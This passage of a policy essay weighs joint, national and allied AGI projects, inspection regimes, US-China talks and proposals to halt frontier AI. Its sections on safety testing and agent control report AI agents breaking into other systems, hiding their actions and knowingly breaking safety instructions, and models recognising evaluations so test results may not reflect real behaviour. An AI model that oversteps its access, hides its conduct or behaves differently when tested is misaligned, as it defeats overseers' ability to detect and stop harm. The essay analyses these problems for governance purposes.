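| Location of data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | The United States |
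| What restrains the United States | Votes on major decisions, divided weights and kill switches | Partners can withdraw money, staff and equipment |
| Other frontier developers | Members ban large training runs without permission | Chipmakers sell the newest chips to the partnership first |
| China | Can join after the founders | Stays outside, but may receive information and inspect |

Belfield ranks an allied project ahead of private and national ones on five of seven qualities: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He ranks it first on preventing misuse because Washington would have to explain its plans to allies and companies, making it harder for a president to use the project for a surprise attack or against democracy at home. That ranking seems generous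 for a project in which the US government makes the decisions.

Belfield's argument that states might have to share the cost of AGI has weakened since 2024. He thought that for a company, spending hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company". Anthropic has since promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing. Governments might still want a joint project for the control it would give them, but companies have shown that they can raise much of the money.

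### Would negotiations take too long?

The IAEA opened in 1957, but states didn't agree on its standard inspection rules until the early 1970s. If a joint AGI project took as long to set up, companies might build AGI first.

MacAskill proposes saving time by starting with a small group of countries and interim rules, as Intelsat did. The other countries could also strengthen their position by agreeing on their demands before approaching Washington. Belfield suggests a pilot project with one computing cluster. If it worked, governments would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, as CERN's members have done with successive accelerators. Both proposals would use existing companies, so neither would require a new laboratory.

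That is a good answer to the worry about a slow start. Decisions might still be slow afterwards. The United States could make ordinary ones by itself, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would take longer because several governments would have to agree. Some delay before a dangerous release might be useful, though.

Getting governments to want an agreement could take longer than writing one. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, because other countries would then make stronger threats and Washington would accept higher costs. But he thinks American leaders will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would be a larger part of a joint project's appeal, though it would matter less if companies were willing to pay.

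### Spies among the partners

More countries would mean more people for spies to recruit. Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen who had arrived with Britain's scientists. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea undesirable.

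Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He would keep the data centres in the United States and put American security agencies in charge of them. Staff might have to undergo intrusive background checks, get permission to travel and work in windowless offices without their personal phones. He admits that such conditions would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their work.

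MacAskill's plan is harder to protect from spies because it puts half the data centres abroad. Dividing the weights helps protect stored copies. If a thief had an independent 20% chance of stealing each founder's part, the chance of getting at least six of the nine would be about 0.3%. But if the model were running in just two countries and the thief had a 20% chance in each, the chance of stealing it from at least one would be 36%. Keeping everything in the United States would be safer against foreign spies but would give the partners much less protection against the United States.

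### Countries that stay outside

A joint project that didn't stop other developers would be another competitor. Intelsat faced rivals even though its members had agreed to limits on rival systems. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and a private American competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. By then Intelsat had dominated the business for more than 20 years, but an AGI project might lose its advantage to a rival within months.

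Under MacAskill's proposal, member countries would ban large training runs outside the project. They could offer other countries that stayed in good standing cheap access to some models, a small share of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused the offer would lose all AI-related trade.

China would give up its own frontier models for rather little. Its free shares would be just under 1% of the equity. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1% of the investment, so China would have to invest to get one. It would also have to trust a promise about its sovereignty that Washington could stop the organisation from enforcing. The deal looks much better for a country that has no realistic chance of building AGI itself.

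Belfield proposes that chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. This wouldn't be a ban, but other developers would have to join or work with older hardware. The newest chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced, and they go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile them for long. Each step in making them also depends on a few companies, all based in the United States or friendly countries.

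Chip controls work only if governments maintain them. In 2024 Belfield expected the restrictions on China to keep tightening, but the United States now approves some chip sales to China. Chinese developers have also stayed close behind American ones with much less compute. Chip controls could delay a rival, but on this evidence they wouldn't stop it from competing.

### Should inspection come first?

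Some people who want binding limits on AI think a joint laboratory is a distraction. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will rather than research. They want governments to agree first on what nobody may build, then create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have both called for such an agency.

Belfield's plan largely fits this order, because regulators and inspectors could start work long before the allied partnership trained anything. The nuclear precedent fits it less well, because the IAEA was more than ten years old when states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An agency can therefore begin with modest duties and gain stronger ones later.

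Belfield answers three common objections to the comparison with the IAEA:

- Countries don't agree about how dangerous AI is. He replies that testing frontier models will produce evidence, and that the main governments already see a security risk.
- AI is software, which inspectors can't see or count. He replies that training it takes a great deal of hardware. In 2024 he expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.
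- The IAEA has failed. He replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it.

The hardware argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous data centres. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less convincing if better algorithms or widely scattered computers removed that need. Companies would also worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. American drug companies helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason, so he suggests that inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

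MacAskill's treaty depends on inspection from the start, because nobody could tell whether a country was in good standing without checking that it wasn't training a large model. Supporters of a joint project can argue that it would make inspection easier, since there would be fewer sites to visit and the partners would already be sharing records of each training run. But an inspection agency could do useful work without a joint laboratory, so it makes sense to build the agency first. The agency alone wouldn't give smaller countries any control over an AGI that an American company had built legally, which remains the best reason to consider a joint project.

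### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries most able to build AGI, have agreed to talk about AI but are not discussing a joint project or inspections. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China described the talks as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and said it respected the American wording.

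The AI incident channel between the United States and China could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report such incidents, although the Super Intelligence Force is considering one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

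Cold War rivals began with similar steps. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. A year later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles, and each side checked the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert,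 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

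## What would stay hard to govern in any institution?

Whoever builds AGI will have to decide how to control it before anyone has seen it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time they do, changing it has become slow and expensive.

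*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The harm is now obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is hard.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't claim the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He also advised keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Frontier AI is heading the other way, towards huge data centres and contracts that developers can't cancel.

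Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who can't predict any harms can't know how much to spend on it. He thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance of their harms and knowledge that comes too late. He accepts that slower development can be justified where experience lets people predict a danger fairly reliably. AI seems to be in this middle position, because researchers have seen models deceive people and escape from tests, but nobody has seen an AGI.

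AGI may also be harder to govern than the car, because a misaligned AGI might do its worst damage before it left the laboratory. Cars did most of their damage after millions of people had bought them, which left time to add catalytic converters and remove lead from petrol.

### Models change faster than laws

Four frontier developers released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5, while several AI measures in Congress took more than a year, and in the slowest case 664 days, to get from proposal to enactment.

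That comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the 664-day measure concerned a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, which nobody had much reason to hurry, and GPT-5.1 was a fairly small update. But laws on frontier AI have also been slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on the largest models until August 2026, more than five years later.

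ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent recalled that the original approach had worked badly for general-purpose models, so the final version treated them somewhat separately. Another said that even after years of drafting, many people still thought the Act was rushed and came too early.

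A law can also become outdated. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers can now improve a model by giving it more compute when it answers questions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may make such thresholds less effective. A model below the threshold could then be more dangerous than one above it.

The best reply is that governments don't need a new law for every model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that courts can apply old rules to new cases and legislatures can amend those rules, though it accepts that legal responses often come too late. Officials can also act quickly when they already have the power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

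Legislators can make some decisions in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices pass a preset level, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to stop if a model exceeded a preset limit in testing.

A rule like that works only if testing keeps up. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days, and its only safety team needs 90 days to check each one. By day 360 the developer has built six models and the team has checked three. A second team would clear the backlog, but each check would still end 30 days after the next model was ready, so the developer would have to wait or go ahead without the results.

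A government laboratory or an international project would face the same choice of whether to build models faster than it can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this choice from the scientific problem of understanding AI. An institution can decide to limit its pace even if nobody knows how to explain what a model is doing.

If it doesn't wait, more will depend on whoever is in charge, as Bostrom argued when he compared a fast transition to a military campaign. He proposed bringing the developer and the government much closer together, through regular meetings with technical experts and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a permanent oversight board. If the stakes were high enough, the president and leaders of Congress might attend the meetings too.

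This would help officials act in time, but it would also move decisions from legislatures and courts, which work in public, to a small group that works in private. If one member were reckless or corrupt, the others might have only days to notice.

### What can a safety test prove?

A safety test can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than it can prove that a model is safe. A model that helps a tester design a weapon is clearly able to do so, but a model that doesn't help may also be able to, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way.

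Suppose a model behaves well in all of 3,000 randomly chosen test tasks. The testers can then be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. If it then did a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day. Even that modest assurance holds only if the model behaves the same way in real work as in tests.

A model that behaves well in a test might not behave well in real use, because models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of records from tests and from real use. Their results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one record of each kind, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. That model is now well over a year old, so today's best models may have caught up with people.

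A model that detects a test may or may not behave differently. If it does, a good result shows only how it behaves when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

Developers also design many of the tests. They know their models best, but they want to release them. A government project would have the same conflict of interest if its testers worked for the people who had promised the president results. Independent testers reduce this conflict, though they still rely on the same immature science.

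*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities advance quickly while knowledge about harms and safeguards is partial and arrives late. This is close to Collingridge's problem, except that the technology keeps changing while people study it.

Overseers can work around some of these limits by using several kinds of evidence. They can monitor models in real work, have outsiders write tests that the developer hasn't seen, and study a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also search old records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found the three break-ins by its models when it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, and later found a fourth.

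Such incidents are easy to miss. If each of the first three filled one record, an inspector who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. An automated search of every record is much more likely to find them, but Anthropic's search found the break-ins only after they had happened.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful rule for overseers: a developer who claims a system is safe should also state what evidence would show that it isn't. A regulator could then look for that evidence, and the developer would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

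### Copies and cheaper training

A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. Anyone can download such a model's weights, and users can also remove many of its safeguards.

Open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the average gap at about three months. 80,000 Hours says Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months, which gives a rough second estimate because many leading Chinese models have open weights. Neither figure measures how far behind open models are in a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a virus.

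On those figures, an institution that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model might have three to six months before something similar is available to everyone. That may be enough time to repair important software, but it is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new virus unless most of the work is already done.

Training also takes less compute as methods improve. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, although the true figure could be from five to 14 months. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about a thousandth as many in just under seven years.

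Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A developer would need about 290,000 of them to complete 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, and they would draw around 400 megawatts, including cooling. Completing a thousandth as many operations in the same time would take 290 chips, which would fit in a large room.

Public control is therefore more realistic for the most advanced models than for AI in general. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that governing frontier models is achievable, but that a single set of rules for all AI is unlikely to work at present, because smaller developers soon acquire the same abilities as the leading ones and the state can't easily see what they do.

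The first AGI will probably come from the frontier, so controlling the frontier is useful, but that control is temporary for any particular level of ability. If AGI is dangerous only because people might misuse it, the institution that builds it first can give everyone else some time to prepare. But if every AGI is likely to escape human control, a few years' delay will help only if researchers use it to find a way to prevent that.

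### What inspectors can count

Most plans to slow AI development target compute, because hardware is easier to control than software. Each chip has to be made in a factory and can only be in one place at a time. Software can be copied without a factory and used in many places at once, and people can carry research ideas in their heads.

Rivals have allowed inspections of physical things before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 arrangement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The inspectors could count the missiles, so neither country had to trust the other's promises.

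Inspectors could count AI chips too, and compare the total with sales records and electricity use. They would then have a good chance of finding a very large undeclared data centre. They could also estimate the maximum amount of training a declared one could have done.

A developer could be using a data centre running at full power to serve customers, make its models more capable or study their safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats these as competing uses of the same compute. To tell which was happening, inspectors would need trustworthy records of the work, or chips designed to report it.

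Inspectors also couldn't infer a model's goals or capabilities from the number of operations used to train it. A small run with a new method might produce something more dangerous than a large run with an old one. Counting chips helps inspectors decide where to look, but someone still has to examine the model.

### Can an institution control its own agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so it had about as much formal control over the work as any institution could have.

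Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the damage in time to make a difference. OpenAI fell short on detection. Its engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI could then stop the agents, but it couldn't undo the intrusion into another company's systems.

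A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reviewed the incident in September. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident didn't guarantee that people could control more capable systems.

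Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the UN's AI panel should have emphasized failures of corporate oversight rather than misalignment. They want governments to rely on established methods such as corporate liability. In their view, treating AI incidents as a technical mystery makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility.

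The two accounts are compatible, because a misaligned agent is most dangerous where security is poor. They differ more over how much an institution can gain from better management. Tucker and colleagues' account implies that an institution can prevent most such incidents by following ordinary security practice, while the panel's implies that those precautions will become less reliable as agents learn to plan around them. One incident can't settle this, but the flaws that OpenAI found and fixed before resuming training in October suggest that ordinary precautions could still help a lot.

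Neither account gives much reason to think a different owner would have done better. A state laboratory that ran the same agents with the same security would probably have had the same accident. The consequences might have been worse, because a foreign government could mistake a break-in by an American military project for a deliberate attack. The UN panel warned that a local failure could spread across national borders.

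Institutions can improve their chances of governing a system by deciding who has the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for each important decision and an independent observer to watch the institution test whether it can stop the system. They also want staff to be protected like Toyota's assembly workers, any of whom can pull a cord to halt the production line without being punished. These measures are cheap and would work in a company or a government. However, they would do little if an agent could evade shutdown, because they only govern people.

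### Hard to govern or ungovernable?

Despite these limits, frontier models have so far been governable. The US government has taken models off the market, OpenAI has paused its own training, and large data centres are still easy to find.

The claim is much stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can enforce a ban on a file that people all over the world have already copied. It may also be true of a superintelligence that doesn't want people to control it. We have no record of governing such a system, and we might learn little from success with weaker ones.

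No form of governance provides complete control. Laws against murder don't prevent every murder, but people still think they are worth having. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that nobody should expect absolute control over all AI development.

A society survives individual murders, but it might not survive one failure with AGI. If an excellent oversight system had a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 26%. Reducing the yearly chance to 0.1% would lower that to about 3%. Oversight that is good enough for aircraft might therefore be far from good enough for AGI.

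This is the best argument for the stronger claim, but it assumes that a single failure would be final and that the yearly risk wouldn't fall. The risk might fall if institutions learned from smaller accidents or used reliable AI systems to help control new ones. Someone who accepts both assumptions has good reason to think that nobody should build AGI yet.

### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that view. Founded in 2000, MIRI spent years on technical AI safety research and has shifted its focus towards policy since 2023. In its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue that developers are on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no reliable way to steer it. Barnett and Scher expect that, by default, this will lead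 to a loss of control that probably kills everyone.

Under their plan, governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it everywhere. At some point they would use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without a catastrophe, which might take decades.

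Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, companies carry on with little interference. In the third, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
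|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the low ratings in the first row assume that the Halt works. They acknowledge that a Halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

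The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, attracted much wider support. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and public figures from the political left and right.

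The statement would allow AI development up to some point short of superintelligence, so it might not forbid AGI. This limit makes the statement easier to support but harder to apply. If AGI could quickly improve itself, a ban that began at superintelligence might come too late.

The Off Switch is easier to defend than the Halt. A government that thinks the danger is small might still want to be able to stop a project that terrorists had stolen or that had gone badly wrong. Barnett and Scher think governments should have that ability even if they never agree on when to use it.

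A Halt requires much more confidence that the danger is serious, and reasonable people disagree about how serious it is. Collingridge's advice gives some support to advocates of a Halt. Governments that stopped too early would lose years of medical and economic progress, but they could start again. They might never be able to reverse the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

### Who would enforce it?

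All the countries that lead in AI would have to stop, or the most careful would fall behind. Bostrom doubts that the political will for such a binding agreement exists. He also expects that an international agency strong enough to govern AGI would take years or decades to develop and would still struggle with enforcement. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei, who wants a slower pace, has called the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

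In *Governing rapid technological change*, only 9% of the experts thought safety concerns were likely to lead to severe restrictions on larger models within a few years. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026, so they might be less sceptical now. Political will can also change quickly after a disaster, which is one reason to build the Off Switch early.

A Halt would become harder to enforce over time. At first, inspectors could look for data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. If training kept getting more efficient at the rate Epoch estimated, within seven years they would have to look for groups of a few hundred chips. Governments could slow that trend by restricting research into better training methods, but they would then have to police scientists as well as data centres.

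An agency that could inspect any computer room, restrict research and shut down projects in every country would need strong checks on its own power. A government might use the inspections to spy on its opponents, or exempt its own military from the ban. The countries and companies with the best models when the Halt began might also keep their advantage for decades.

Supporters can fairly answer that an agency with the power to stop AGI would be less dangerous than an organisation that had built it. The agency wouldn't need powerful AI, and its members could divide its authority so that no single country controlled it. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of lasting bad government as medium under a Halt and high under a US national project.

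The comparison most favours a short Halt, when inspectors need to watch only a few very large sites. A decades-long Halt would require much more surveillance and give the agency time to become entrenched, so its founders would need to settle in advance who could lift the ban and on what evidence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for scientific consensus and public support, but does not specify who would decide that the world had reached either.
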